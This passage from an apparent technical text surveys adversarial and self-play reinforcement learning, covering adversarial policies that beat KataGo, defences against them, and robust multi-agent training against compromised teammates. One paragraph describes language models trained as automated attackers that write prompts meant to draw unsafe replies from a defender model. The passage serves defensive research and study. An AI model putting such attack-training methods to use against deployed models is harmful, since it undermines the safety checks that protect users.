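Policy gradient methods, which include training with an actor and a critic, are the simplest choice for self-play and the one most obviously at risk of cycling. The remedy is to pull the policy constantly towards a fixed reference. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, call their version *magnetic mirror descent* (MMD). At each information state, the next policy is

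$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[q_t(a)\right] - \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho) - \frac{1}{\eta}\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_t).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two policies are identical and grows as they differ.

- The first term favours actions with a high value $q_t(a)$, given how both sides currently play.
- The second penalises distance from $\rho$, the *magnet*, which is usually the policy that picks every action with equal probability. The temperature $\alpha$ sets the strength of the pull.
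- The third penalises distance from the current policy $\pi_t$, so a small step size $\eta$ means small changes.

The magnet stops the cycling. Without it, the simplest form of the update is the pair of gradient steps that spiralled outwards at the two doors. Sokota and colleagues prove that in two-player zero-sum games, the magnet makes the current policies, and not just their averages, converge exponentially fast if the steps are small enough. The policies converge to a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which each player does as well as it can after allowing for the penalty.

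That isn't quite a Nash equilibrium. At the two doors without an alarm, a uniform magnet with $\alpha = 0.5$ leaves the guard at $q = 0.689$ instead of 2/3, with an exploitability of 0.02. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.01 reduces the exploitability to 0.002 but slows learning, because the proof holds only for step sizes up to $\alpha/L^2$, where $L$ is 2 in this game. At the largest such step size, the distance to the limit is guaranteed to halve within 12 steps for $\alpha = 0.5$ and within about 28,000 for $\alpha = 0.01$.

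The usual compromise is to start with a strong pull towards the magnet and weaken it during training. *Regularised Nash dynamics* (R-NaD) instead builds the penalty into the rewards and moves the magnet, periodically resetting it to the current policy. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) explains that R-NaD provably converges to a Nash equilibrium, while the exploitability of MMD with a fixed magnet stays above zero.

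The original proofs apply to policies written as one large plan for the whole game. A network instead gives action probabilities separately at each information state, and Kubicek and colleagues report that a recent proof covers this form. But the proofs concern exact updates, which a network trained on sampled games only approximates.

*Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a standard single-agent algorithm, has components with similar effects. It usually includes an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness much as a uniform magnet does, and it clips each update to limit how far the policy can move.

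### A comparison on five games

This resemblance led Rudolph and colleagues to ask whether ordinary policy gradients, properly tuned, do as well in hidden-information games as the methods designed for them. Researchers had largely not tested the belief that policy gradients do worse, because they rarely had exact exploitability values for larger games. Many papers used Leduc poker, which has only 936 information states. Others reported head-to-head matches, which may not produce a consistent ranking because A can beat B, B can beat C and C can beat A.

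They wrote code that computes exact exploitability in under two minutes for the four board games and for a version of Liar's Dice with 15.7 million information states. They then compared seven algorithms. NFSP represented fictitious play, PSRO represented double oracle, and ESCHER represented CFR. The generic policy gradient methods were MMD, PPO and PPG, a relative of PPO. The seventh algorithm was R-NaD.

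Each algorithm was tested in 50 configurations, 350 in total. Every configuration ran on every game with three random seeds, for a total of 5,250 runs of 10 million steps each. The best five configurations for each algorithm and game then ran again with ten new seeds, so that a lucky first run could not decide the result. This added 1,750 runs, and the whole experiment took over 345,000 CPU hours.

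The generic policy gradient methods performed roughly equally well, and none of the other four algorithms outperformed them. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game. PSRO sometimes found an equilibrium in Dark Hex but did badly in the other board games. In Abrupt Dark Hex, at least half of PSRO's configurations ended with an exploitability of 1, meaning they would lose every game to a best response. With the same total number of steps, training each new policy for 20 times as long made PSRO's results worse.

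Low default entropy bonuses may explain why policy gradient methods have a poor reputation. The best average results came with coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2, but seven widely used libraries default to values between 0 and 0.01, so someone who ran PPO with the default settings would have seen it fail.

Rudolph and colleagues say that they have not established their hypothesis. Four of the five games are similar, and the ranking of the algorithms varies even among these five. They tested one algorithm from each older family, using the original versions of NFSP and PSRO, although dozens of variants exist. Other settings or longer training might have changed the ranking, and early experiments suggested that every algorithm was still improving after 10 million steps. They ask readers to scrutinise their tuning, since they expected the older families to lose. The starting values were asymmetric,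 because the policy gradients began with an entropy coefficient from earlier work on MMD, which had used two of the same games, while NFSP began with settings for Leduc poker.

Newer versions of the losing methods include those in *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) and *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026). Policy gradient methods have also improved, and *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a modified version with over 15% lower exact exploitability than PPO, MMD and PPG.

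The absolute figures matter more to a defender than the ranking. When Rudolph and colleagues tested their version of MMD in Abrupt Dark Hex, a trained opponent could gain about 0.20, equivalent to winning roughly 60% of games. Discounted CFR reached 0.001 on the same game by traversing the whole game tree, which is impossible in the games people most want to play.

### Stratego, Generals.io and Fog of War chess

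Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than $10^{33}$ possible ways. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2026) presents Ataraxos, the first program to beat the best humans at Stratego. One network learns to place the pieces and another to move them, both by regularised self-play. The regularisation starts strong and the updates start large, and both shrink during training. When the regularisation weakened too fast, the policy stopped randomising and often became easy to exploit.

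During a match, a third network predicts the hidden pieces. Ataraxos samples possible boards from these predictions, simulates play after each candidate move, and makes one more MMD update for the current decision only. The predictions rest on the assumption that the opponent plays as Ataraxos would, and the penalty for leaving the trained policy limits the harm when that assumption is wrong. Without the penalty, search lowered the program's rating from 2095 to 1733, because the search exploited quirks of Ataraxos's own network that other opponents don't share.

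Generals.io is an online strategy game in which each player sees only the squares near its own territory. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) trained a network against its current self, using PPO with an entropy bonus and rewarding only wins and losses. Training used no human games and no pool of past opponents. The main additions were a curriculum that started the two players close together and a running average of the network's parameters, which played better than the latest parameters.

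*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) takes the opposite approach with Obscuro, a Fog of War chess program that does all its computation during the game. In this variant, a player sees only the squares its pieces can move to. Obscuro lists every position consistent with its observations, often up to a million, and samples a few hundred. It builds a small game from the sample and solves it approximately with a variant of CFR, using the ordinary chess engine Stockfish to evaluate positions where the search stops. To keep the small game manageable, it drops positions that matter only through long chains of reasoning about what each player knows. Zhang and Sandholm acknowledge that this is not always sound in theory.

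| Program | Computing | Against the top humans | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ataraxos (Stratego) | 16 H100 GPUs for a week and 4 for four days, under $8,000 | 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion | 38–2 against visitors to the 2025 world championship |
| Generals.io agent | 4 GPUs for seven days | 189–67 and 32–18 against the two highest-rated players | 946 wins in 1,147 rated games, first in ten weekly rankings |
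| Obscuro (Fog of War chess) | Consumer hardware | 16–4 against the top-ranked player | 97–3 against other humans, 85.1% against the previous best program |

The Stratego result also shows how quickly costs have fallen. DeepMind trained DeepNash with R-NaD in 2022 at an estimated cost of \$3 million to \$4.5 million at 2025 prices, and it did not reach the level of the top players.

### What a winning record proves

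A match result depends on who was playing and what they were trying to do. DeepNash won 42 of 50 counted games online against people who didn't know they were playing a program. At the 2023 world championship it won 19 games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players it met. Ataraxos faced a harder test against Niemeijer, who knew that its strategy would not change, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and earned extra money for every win.

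Even so, 20 games cannot bound the worst case. If a policy has a fatal weakness that a strong human finds by chance in one game out of a thousand, there is a 98% chance that it won't show up in a 20-game match. An attacker who knows about the weakness can use it in every game, as trained attackers did against superhuman Go programs. Nobody has computed the exact exploitability of these three programs, because their games are too large.

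Search during play makes a guarantee even harder because it changes the policy after training. Kubicek and colleagues discuss a safe way to search, called a *resolving gadget*. When the program re-solves part of the game, it gives the imagined opponent the option to leave at the start of that part and take what it could have won against the original policy. If the program includes every position consistent with the public information and solves the resulting game exactly, its new policy is no more exploitable than the old one.

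They also prove that a fixed magnet limits the damage without a gadget. If the original policy has exploitability $\varepsilon$ and training continues over the whole game with regularisation strength $\eta$, the final exploitability is at most

$$\varepsilon + R_{\max}\sqrt{4\varepsilon/\eta}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\eta = 0.1$ and payoffs between −1 and 1, the bound is 0.64, so the guarantee is weak unless the original policy is very good. When the program re-solves only part of the game, exploitability in the full game can exceed this bound.

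All these convergence results are for two players with opposite interests. Fictitious play also converges when everyone shares the same reward, but Abernethy and colleagues note that it can fail to converge in general games. Finding an equilibrium of a general-sum game is hard even when the whole payoff table is available, so step 3 of PSRO can no longer be solved quickly.

Reaching an equilibrium also guarantees less, because a policy from one equilibrium can fail when paired with a policy from another. Suppose two guards have to cover doors A and B without communicating. Sending the first to A and the second to B is an equilibrium, and so is the reverse. If two training runs reach different equilibria, a guard from one run and a guard from the other may both go to A, leaving B open. Lanctot and colleagues found that independently trained agents overfit to their training partners in this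 way, and that the problem gets worse as the agents see less of their surroundings.

Self-play can still work well in practice for teams. The methods behind Ataraxos set new records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and beat the best earlier programs at *dou dizhu*, in which two players team up against a third. In both games, though, teammates all want their team to win.

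## Training against learned attackers

In self-play, the attacker trains against a defender that keeps changing, so it may never have time to find the defender's worst weakness. *Alternating adversarial training* gives it that time by holding one side still while the other learns:

1. Freeze the defender's policy.
2. Train an attacker against it by reinforcement learning.
3. Freeze the attacker and retrain the defender against a mix of this attacker and earlier ones.
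4. Return to step 1 with the new defender.

The goal is still the best worst case,

$$\min_{\pi^{\text{def}}}\ \max_{\pi^{\text{att}}}\ L(\pi^{\text{def}}, \pi^{\text{att}}).$$

Step 2 approximates the inner maximum, and step 3 moves the defender towards the outer minimum. If step 2 produces a weak attacker, the defender looks safer than it is, and step 3 has little to correct.

The result also depends on how step 3 uses the old attackers. At the two doors without an alarm, a guard who always watches B produces an attacker who always picks A. If the guard retrains on that attacker alone, it moves to A and the next attacker picks B, the same cycle as in self-play. If the guard instead trains on both stored attackers and minimises its average loss, it returns to watching B every night, with a worst-case loss of 1. Minimising the larger of the two losses gives the safe mixture, $q = 2/3$, which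 PSRO would find by weighting the stored policies. Two stored attackers are enough here only because the intruder has two options.

Pinto and colleagues brought this kind of training to deep reinforcement learning in 2017 as *robust adversarial reinforcement learning*. One network learned to control a simulated robot while another learned to push it off balance. In 2019 Gleave and colleagues used step 2 alone as an attack. They froze agents that had learned simulated contact sports by self-play, then trained new opponents, called *adversarial policies*, against them. Some of these opponents won without touching the victim, by moving in ways it had never seen. According to *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023), such attackers needed less than 3% of the victim's training steps, and a victim retrained against one of them could get worse against others.

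Those victims played below human level, so their weaknesses might have come from a lack of skill. Researchers could test this in Go, where the best programs are far better than any human.

### Three defences for a Go program

KataGo is a leading open-source Go program that learned by self-play. In 2023 Wang and colleagues trained an attacker that beat it in 97% of games, even though the attacker loses to human amateurs. The attacker lures KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's own, then surrounds the ring and captures it. A human would capture the small group first. KataGo searches ahead before each move, and the amount of search is measured in *visits*. Even with ten million visits per move, KataGo lost 72% of games.

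Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They trained new attackers against each one, starting from earlier attackers or checkpoints. The attackers could run the defender's network on any position but could not read its parameters.

KataGo's developer introduced the first defence in December 2022, starting some self-play games from hand-written ring positions. These games made up 0.08% of self-play at first and later a few tenths of a percent. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker, but new attackers beat it. In February 2024 the developer added positions from two of the new attackers, which cut one's win rate from 65% to 3% and the other's from 91% to 0%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which won 75% of games.

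The second defence was nine rounds of alternating training. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. It quickly learned to win over 95% of games against that attacker at 256 visits, but rarely all of them. The final defender still lost 59% of games to the final attacker at 4,096 visits, and it also lost to two attackers trained without access to the intermediate defenders.

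The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. With enough search, the transformer program played at roughly the level of top humans, and it won two of three games against professionals. A retrained attacker beat it 78% of the time.

The table gives the attackers' win rates at three levels of search by the defender. KataGo is superhuman from about 64 visits.

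| Defender | Attacker | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Attacker's compute as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Original ring attacker | – | 97% | – | 10% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attacker | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | New ring attacker | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Another new ring attacker | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
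| Nine rounds of alternating training | Final attacker in the series | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of alternating training | First separate attacker | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| Nine rounds of alternating training | Second separate attacker | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |
| Transformer | Original ring attacker, not retrained | 2.5% | – | – | 393% |
| Transformer | Retrained ring attacker | – | – | 78% | 467% |

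The compute figures include the training of any earlier attacker that the new one started from. The transformer's figures exceed 100% because it was trained for only 563 GPU-days (days on one graphics processor), compared with tens of thousands for the KataGo networks. Retraining the attacker against it took about 409 GPU-days.

Alternating training made attacks harder. The two separate attackers won only 4% and 5% of games once the defender used 4,096 visits. But the defender also became weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of games to the original KataGo network when both used 4,096 visits. Over nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days, 18 times the 282 needed to train the defender to beat them.

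Both players see the whole Go board, so failures like these do not require hidden information. Nor do they come from a failure to randomise, since perfect play in Go needs no randomness. A defender that sees only part of the game can have the same kind of weakness and also be uncertain about where the attacker is.

### Why most of the attacks formed rings

All the attackers in the table except the "gift" attacker used rings. Their attacks differed mainly in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. A human who can beat one can almost certainly beat them all, but KataGo's network did not reliably generalize from one kind of ring to the next.

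KataGo's developer, David Wu, offers an explanation in the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the study. Rings are rare in self-play, so the network gets little practice with them. The number of possible ring positions is also enormous, because the size of the ring, the state of the group inside and the room each group has left can all vary independently. Once an attacker can exploit one flaw, it gains little by searching for others. Wu therefore expects each attacker to settle more or less arbitrarily on one or two flaws and leave the rest undiscovered.

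Part of the resemblance arises because most of the attackers began as copies of an earlier ring attacker. However, one of the separate attackers started from a checkpoint saved before the original attacker had learned to make rings, and it learned to make them anyway. The gift attacker started from the same checkpoint but learned to get KataGo to give away two stones for nothing, after which a rule against repeating positions prevents KataGo from recapturing. More search fixes this flaw more easily than the ring flaw, because the mistake plays out within two or three moves.

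Since the transformer was vulnerable too, Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause. They suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program trains only against an opponent that plays the way it does. They suggest that PSRO, or the method behind DeepNash, might discover ring attacks and teach the program to defend against them, but they did not test either.

A later network combines both designs. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared it with a plain convolutional network in 720 games against the original ring attacker, all starting from positions that already contained a ring. The attacker won 23.91% of games against the combined network and 70.44% against the plain one. This is an improvement against a fixed attacker, but training KataGo on hand-written positions had reduced the same attacker's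 success rate to zero before new attackers succeeded. Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against the combined network.

KataGo has since released transformer networks of its own. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but this is evidence about ordinary play, not attacks. Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* lists circular groups among the things Go programs still struggle with.

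### An attacker with partial control

The Go attackers chose every move their side made. A hijacker might have less control, for example over a drone whose operators are fighting to get it back. Liu and colleagues model this with a budget $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. Let $\hat\pi$ be the drone's ordinary policy and $\tilde\pi$ the attacker's. At each step the drone follows

$$\pi^{\text{att}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\hat\pi + \varepsilon\,\tilde\pi,$$

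so the attacker chooses the action with probability $\varepsilon$. Setting $\varepsilon = 1$ gives full control, and $\varepsilon = 0$ means no attack.

The best defence can depend on the budget $\varepsilon$. If the ordinary intruder chooses between the two doors by tossing a coin, $\varepsilon$ has the same role as the share of well-informed intruders in the earlier example, so the guard should always watch B when $\varepsilon$ is below 1/3 and randomise when it is above.

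If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can lower a fixed defender's expected return by at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Like the earlier bound for false observations, this bound is loose over long horizons. No policy can lose more than $1/(1-\gamma)$, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ the bound is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below 0.005.

A small budget can also make an attack harder to notice, because the agent behaves normally most of the time. In RoboSumo, a game in which simulated robots wrestle, Liu and colleagues compared an attacker with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ to an unrestricted attacker that won equally often. The restricted attacker changed the situations the victim saw much less. A defender that relies on spotting strange behaviour could therefore miss an equally effective attack.

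### A defence with a proof

To defend against every attacker within the budget, Liu and colleagues have the attacker learn much faster than the defender. In the first version of their method, the attacker computes a full best response, the defender takes one small step to improve against it, and the process repeats.

At the two doors with full control, this stops the spiral described earlier. The best response is to attack B when $q$ is below 2/3, which raises $q$, and to attack A when $q$ is above 2/3, which lowers it. With a step size of 0.01, each update raises $q$ by 0.02 or lowers it by 0.01. Once $q$ reaches 2/3, the worst-case loss stays within 0.02 of its minimum.

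Computing a full best response for every small step is expensive. In the second version, both sides take ordinary gradient steps, but the attacker's are much larger, so it stays close to a best response. They prove for both versions that, after enough rounds $T$,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \bar L(\pi^{\text{def}}_t) \;\le\; \min_{\pi^{\text{def}}} \bar L(\pi^{\text{def}}) + \delta,$$

where $\bar L$ is the worst-case loss over all attackers within the budget. The number of rounds grows polynomially with $1/\delta$ and the size of the game. The guarantee concerns the average over training, so the method deploys a randomly chosen snapshot instead of the last policy. For the second version, the proof sets the defender's step size in proportion to $\delta^8$ and the attacker's in proportion to $\delta^4$. With $\delta = 0.1$ and constants aside, the attacker's steps are 10,000 times as large.

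The proof assumes a finite game in which both sides see the state and store a separate action distribution for each state. It also assumes exact gradients, a known budget and a known ordinary policy $\hat\pi$. The starting distribution must give enough weight to the states that matter later in the game, or the bound on the number of rounds becomes useless. The proof does not cover a neural network that learns from samples or a defender with a partial view.

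The experiments go beyond these assumptions. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game in which each player sees only its own card, the version with a full best response converged fastest and reached the lowest exploitability. The two-speed version came close when the gap between the step sizes was large enough. In RoboSumo nobody can compute a best response, so Liu and colleagues trained attackers against the finished policies. These attackers did worse against the two-speed defender than against defenders from self-play, fictitious play or single-speed training. This held for budgets of 0.3, 0.7 and 1, but it covers only the attackers that training found.

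### Adapting to one opponent without opening a gap

A defender prepared for every attacker gives up reward against a predictable one. Suppose the current intruder appears from past records to always attack B. If it does, the 2/3 mixture loses 2/3, while always guarding B loses nothing. Each increase of 0.1 in $q$ above 2/3 reduces the loss to this intruder by 0.2 but raises the worst-case loss by 0.1.

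Shen and How (2022), in *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition*, let the defender adapt, but to a deliberately blurred picture of its opponent. They first train a group of five defenders and a group of five attackers against each other. After a few episodes with a new opponent, they fit a model $\hat\pi$ of that opponent by solving

$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi}\left[\, D(\pi, \text{group}) + \lambda_1 \ell_{\text{data}}(\pi) + \lambda_2 \ell_{\text{attack}}(\pi) \,\right],$$

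and train the defenders against the model.

The first term keeps the model close to the group of attackers, which stands in for an equilibrium. The second is low when the model would have taken the actions that the real opponent took. Together they resemble Bayes' rule, with the group as the prior and the records of the opponent's actions as the evidence. The third term, which has no Bayesian counterpart, is low when the model does well against the current defenders, so training keeps pushing the model to exploit gaps that adaptation opens.

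In the experiments, two players controlled different joints of the same simulated body, either a swimmer or a four-legged "ant". The defender tried to move the body forward and the opponent tried to stop it. Shen and How trained an opponent to exploit the defenders, then gave the defenders ten episodes of experience against it. While the defenders adapted, a second opponent kept learning to exploit them. The table gives each version a score for adaptation and a score for robustness to the second opponent. For adaptation, 1 is the result of training directly against the first opponent and 0 is the result of training only against the group. For robustness, 1 is the result of training only against the group and 0 is the result of training directly against the first opponent.

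| Version | Swimmer: adaptation | Swimmer: robustness | Ant: adaptation | Ant: robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 0.50 | 1.01 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Without the group term | 0.67 | −0.92 | 0.76 | −0.60 |
| Without the data term | −0.16 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| Without the attack term | 0.52 | 1.07 | 0.48 | 0.25 |

Defenders trained without the group term adapt slightly better but are much less robust, doing even worse against the second opponent than defenders trained directly against the first. Removing the attack term makes little difference for the swimmer, but for the ant, the second opponent eventually defeats defenders trained without it.

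These scores probably overstate performance somewhat, because Shen and How chose the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ using results against the same two opponents. Both players also saw the full state. With a partial view, the defender would have to infer the opponent's actions before it could fit a model to them, and an opponent could behave misleadingly while the defender collected data.

### Choosing attackers and deciding when to stop

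Keeping old attackers in the training data takes little extra effort and seems to work. In the Go study, the defender's data still included games from every earlier round, and with at least 16 visits each new defender usually beat all the earlier attackers. In trial runs, making 20% or more of the data attack games often weakened the defender's ordinary play, while 5% or less slowed its progress against the attacker, so Tseng and colleagues settled on about 10%. They also cut the defender's learning rate to a tenth of KataGo's default, because the default caused a large initial drop in strength.

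Variety is harder to get. Each Go attacker in the nine rounds started from the previous one, and all nine used rings. Different starting points and training settings help. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) ran 432 differently configured attackers against six defences and found that settings effective against one defence often failed against others. But *DiffFP* (2025) notes that larger populations take more resources to train, with diminishing returns, and that a limited budget leaves many attackers half-trained.

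When agents share some interests, an attacker trained only to lower its partner's reward can sabotage the task for everyone, so the partner learns little. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) avoids this by requiring each agent's policy to be a sensible response to some possible partner. Separate "manipulator" agents steer the learners towards varied behaviour or towards exposing weaknesses in other policies.

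Attackers can also exploit the training rules. Tseng and colleagues found that during training the gift attacker dragged out 59% of its games to the move limit, possibly because the early scoring favoured it. Counting those games as losses reduced the share to 22%, and penalising them more than any normal loss reduced it to zero.

The hardest choice is when to stop training an attacker, because one that has stopped improving may still find new attacks. The original ring attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days and then suddenly found a strategy that worked even against deep search. In the alternating training, the attackers from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did badly against their own defenders, but the final attacker beat all of those defenders. Failed attacks are therefore better evidence of safety when several attackers with different starting points have each had a large budget,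 and reports should state that budget with the result. Stopping an attacker early to save compute also makes the next round less useful, because the defender learns little from training against a weak attacker.

### Language models as attacker and defender

Researchers have begun to train language models in the same way. One model writes a prompt, another replies, and a scoring model judges whether the reply is safe. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) treats this as a zero-sum game and proves that a defender at a Nash equilibrium replies safely to every prompt. Intuitively, if any prompt drew an unsafe reply, the attacker would gain by switching to it. *MAGIC* (2026) gives the two models separate rewards and therefore requires a stronger equilibrium, in which the defender's reply is optimal for every possible prompt, including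 those the attacker never sends. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) shows that its version of the game has exactly one equilibrium when the policies are tables. All three results describe the equilibrium, which a trained network may not reach, and "safe" means whatever the scoring model counts as safe. *AdvEvo-MARL* (2025) reports experiments in which defenders trained with evolving attackers, whose prompts became more varied late in training. This reduced successful attacks by 12% on one test.

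## Defending a team that may contain a compromised member

A compromised member acts from inside the team, unlike the attackers in the Go and wrestling experiments, which were opponents. Its teammates have to decide how far to rely on one another without knowing who is compromised. Engineers call this a *Byzantine failure*, in which part of a system keeps running and looks normal but may do anything.

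Suppose the guard works for ten nights with a colleague who radios in the target under attack. A loyal colleague is always right and a bribed one is always wrong. The chance of a bribe is 30%, the alarm alone stops 62.5% of attacks, and the guard learns each morning where the attack was. A guard who considers only the 30% figure trusts the radio every night, which stops 70% of attacks on average but none if the colleague is bribed. A guard who also uses the morning reports trusts the radio on the first night and knows by morning whether the colleague is loyal. From then on, this guard stops every attack by trusting a loyal colleague, or 62.5% by relying on the alarm if the colleague is bribed. The average over the ten nights is about 87%.

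### Planning on a prior or on an updated belief

*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) builds this idea into a model called the Bayesian adversarial robust Dec-POMDP, or BARDec-POMDP. The model gives each team member $i$ a type $\theta^i$, which is 0 if the member is loyal and 1 if it is compromised. At each step every member chooses an action, but the attacker replaces the action of any member with type 1. The shared reward depends on the actions taken after any replacement. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker controls one member throughout each episode and can switch to another only between episodes.

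A team can plan for this in two ways. An *ex ante* policy maximises the average over the prior,

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta)}\left[\min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta(\pi, \hat\pi)\right],$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the attacker's policy and $V_\theta$ is the team's expected return when the types are $\theta$. An *ex interim* policy replaces the prior $p(\theta)$ with $p(\theta \mid h)$, each member's belief given its own history $h$. The guard who went by the 30% figure was planning ex ante, and the guard who kept track was planning ex interim.

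Li and colleagues prove that, as the number of steps goes to infinity, the ex interim policy weakly dominates the ex ante one, meaning it does at least as well against the worst attacker whichever member is compromised. The proof requires a finite number of types, each with a prior probability above zero. Bayes' rule then makes the belief converge to the true type, and a policy that is optimal for that type cannot do worse than one that balances several types.

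The theorem does not cover the period before the belief settles. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first 100 steps carry 63% of the total weight in the discounted return, so a team that needs 100 steps to identify the traitor may already have lost most of the return it could lose. The belief also converges only if the types produce different observations for the other members. A bribed colleague who reports honestly for nine nights looks the same as an honest one during that time. The colleague does no harm on those nights, but can time their one successful lie for the night when it will do the most damage.

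### Learning the belief with a neural network

To apply Bayes' rule exactly, each member would need to know the attacker's policy, which it won't know after deployment. Li and colleagues therefore train a neural network to estimate the belief. In the simulator the true type is available as a label. If the network assigns probability $p$ to a teammate being compromised, its loss is

$$-\theta \log p - (1-\theta)\log(1-p),$$

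which is small when $p$ is close to the truth. The team's policy takes this estimate as an input alongside the history.

The rest of the method is an actor-critic algorithm. The critic estimates the return from the state, the actions taken and the belief. The loyal members adjust their policies to raise this estimate, and the attacker adjusts its policy to lower it. The attacker learns faster than the team, as in the two-speed method for the wrestling robots. Li and colleagues prove convergence to an ex interim equilibrium under conditions on the step sizes and the smoothness of the value function. They describe proving convergence without such restrictive assumptions as an open problem.

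The method is called EIR-MAPPO, after MAPPO, the multi-agent version of PPO. It was tested on a small matrix game, a foraging game and a StarCraft battle with four marines against three, with a new attacker trained against each finished team. EIR-MAPPO did better than the other methods and about as well as a version that knew the true type. Averaged over a wider set of faults, including random actions and corrupted observations, its results in the three games were 5.8%, 5.9% and 25.5% above those of the other methods.

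The StarCraft recordings show how an ex ante team fails. In one battle, the compromised marine advanced, and two half-healthy teammates retreated as if it were coming to relieve them. This left a badly wounded fourth marine alone under enemy fire, and it died immediately.

### Grading attackers by severity

EIR-MAPPO forms beliefs about who is compromised and trains against an attacker that always tries to do the most damage. Kazari and Dán designed BATPAL for attackers whose aims are also unknown. The team cannot see an attacker's private goal, but it can measure how much harm the attacker does to a fixed team, so BATPAL sorts attackers by that harm.

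The fixed team follows a *reference policy* $\pi_0$, trained with no attacker present. Let $V_{\max}$ be its return when everyone is loyal, and $V_{\min}$ its return when one given member does as much damage as possible. An attacker policy $\rho$ controlling that member has severity

$$\eta_\rho = \frac{V_{\max} - V(\pi_0, \rho)}{V_{\max} - V_{\min}},$$

which runs from 0 for no damage to 1 for the maximum. BATPAL divides this range into $K$ equal levels. For a StarCraft battle called 2s3z, with five units on each side, Kazari and Dán used $V_{\max} = 15.3$ and $V_{\min} = 4$. An attacker that lowers the reference team's return to 11 has severity $4.3/11.3 = 0.38$, which puts it in the second of four levels. With five possible traitors and four levels, the team has to tell apart 21 cases, including the one where everyone is loyal.

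For each level, BATPAL looks for the attacker that does the most damage to the team now in training, while its damage to the reference team stays within the level. If $l$ and $h$ are the lowest and highest reference returns allowed, the attacker minimises

$$V(\pi, \rho) - \lambda \log\left(V(\pi_0, \rho) - l\right) - \lambda \log\left(h - V(\pi_0, \rho)\right).$$

The two logarithms form a *log barrier*. As the reference return approaches either limit, one logarithm falls towards minus infinity, so the penalty grows without bound. For the second level in 2s3z, the limits are 9.65 and 12.475. Halfway between them, the gradients of the two barrier terms cancel, so the attacker can concentrate on hurting the current team.

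One round of training then works as follows:

1. Draw a case at random: either everyone is loyal, or one member is compromised at one of the $K$ levels.
2. Play a batch of episodes with the current team and, if there is an attacker, a second batch in which the same attacker faces the reference team.
3. Update the belief network, a recurrent network that reads one member's history and estimates which case it is in.
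4. Update the team's policy, which takes the history and the belief as inputs.
5. Update the attacker for the level drawn, using both batches.

Kazari and Dán prove that an exact version of the attacker's update approaches a stationary point, where small changes no longer help. That version needs step sizes that take a lot of computation to find, so in practice they use PPO's clipped updates and push the attacker back whenever it leaves its level. The theory behind the joint training also requires the attacker to stay close to a best response. But in the experiments, the attackers and the team had the same learning rate, and each round updated at most one of the $K$ attackers, so every attacker had fewer updates than the team it had to adapt to.

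### What the regret bound guarantees

For an attacker at level $k$, Kazari and Dán bound the regret, which here means the shortfall from the best possible defence against that particular attacker, by

$$\frac{k\,(V_{\max} - V_{\min})}{K}.$$

With one level ($K = 1$), the bound in 2s3z is 11.3 for every attacker. With four levels ($K = 4$), it is 2.8 at the first, 5.7 at the second, 8.5 at the third and 11.3 at the fourth. Using more levels therefore tightens the bound for mild attacks but leaves it unchanged for the worst.

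No defence can earn more than $V_{\max}$. At level $k$, the policy with the best worst case earns at least as much as the reference policy earns in its worst case. By the definition of severity, the reference policy earns at least $V_{\max} - k(V_{\max} - V_{\min})/K$ in that case. Subtracting this value from $V_{\max}$ proves the bound.

However, the second step also shows that the reference policy satisfies the same bound without any robust training. The bound assumes that team members observe the full state, and it applies to a separate policy for each case, as if the team already knew who was compromised and how severely. BATPAL deploys a single policy that has to infer both, so the evidence for it comes from its experiments rather than the bound.

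### Ten attackers and an oracle

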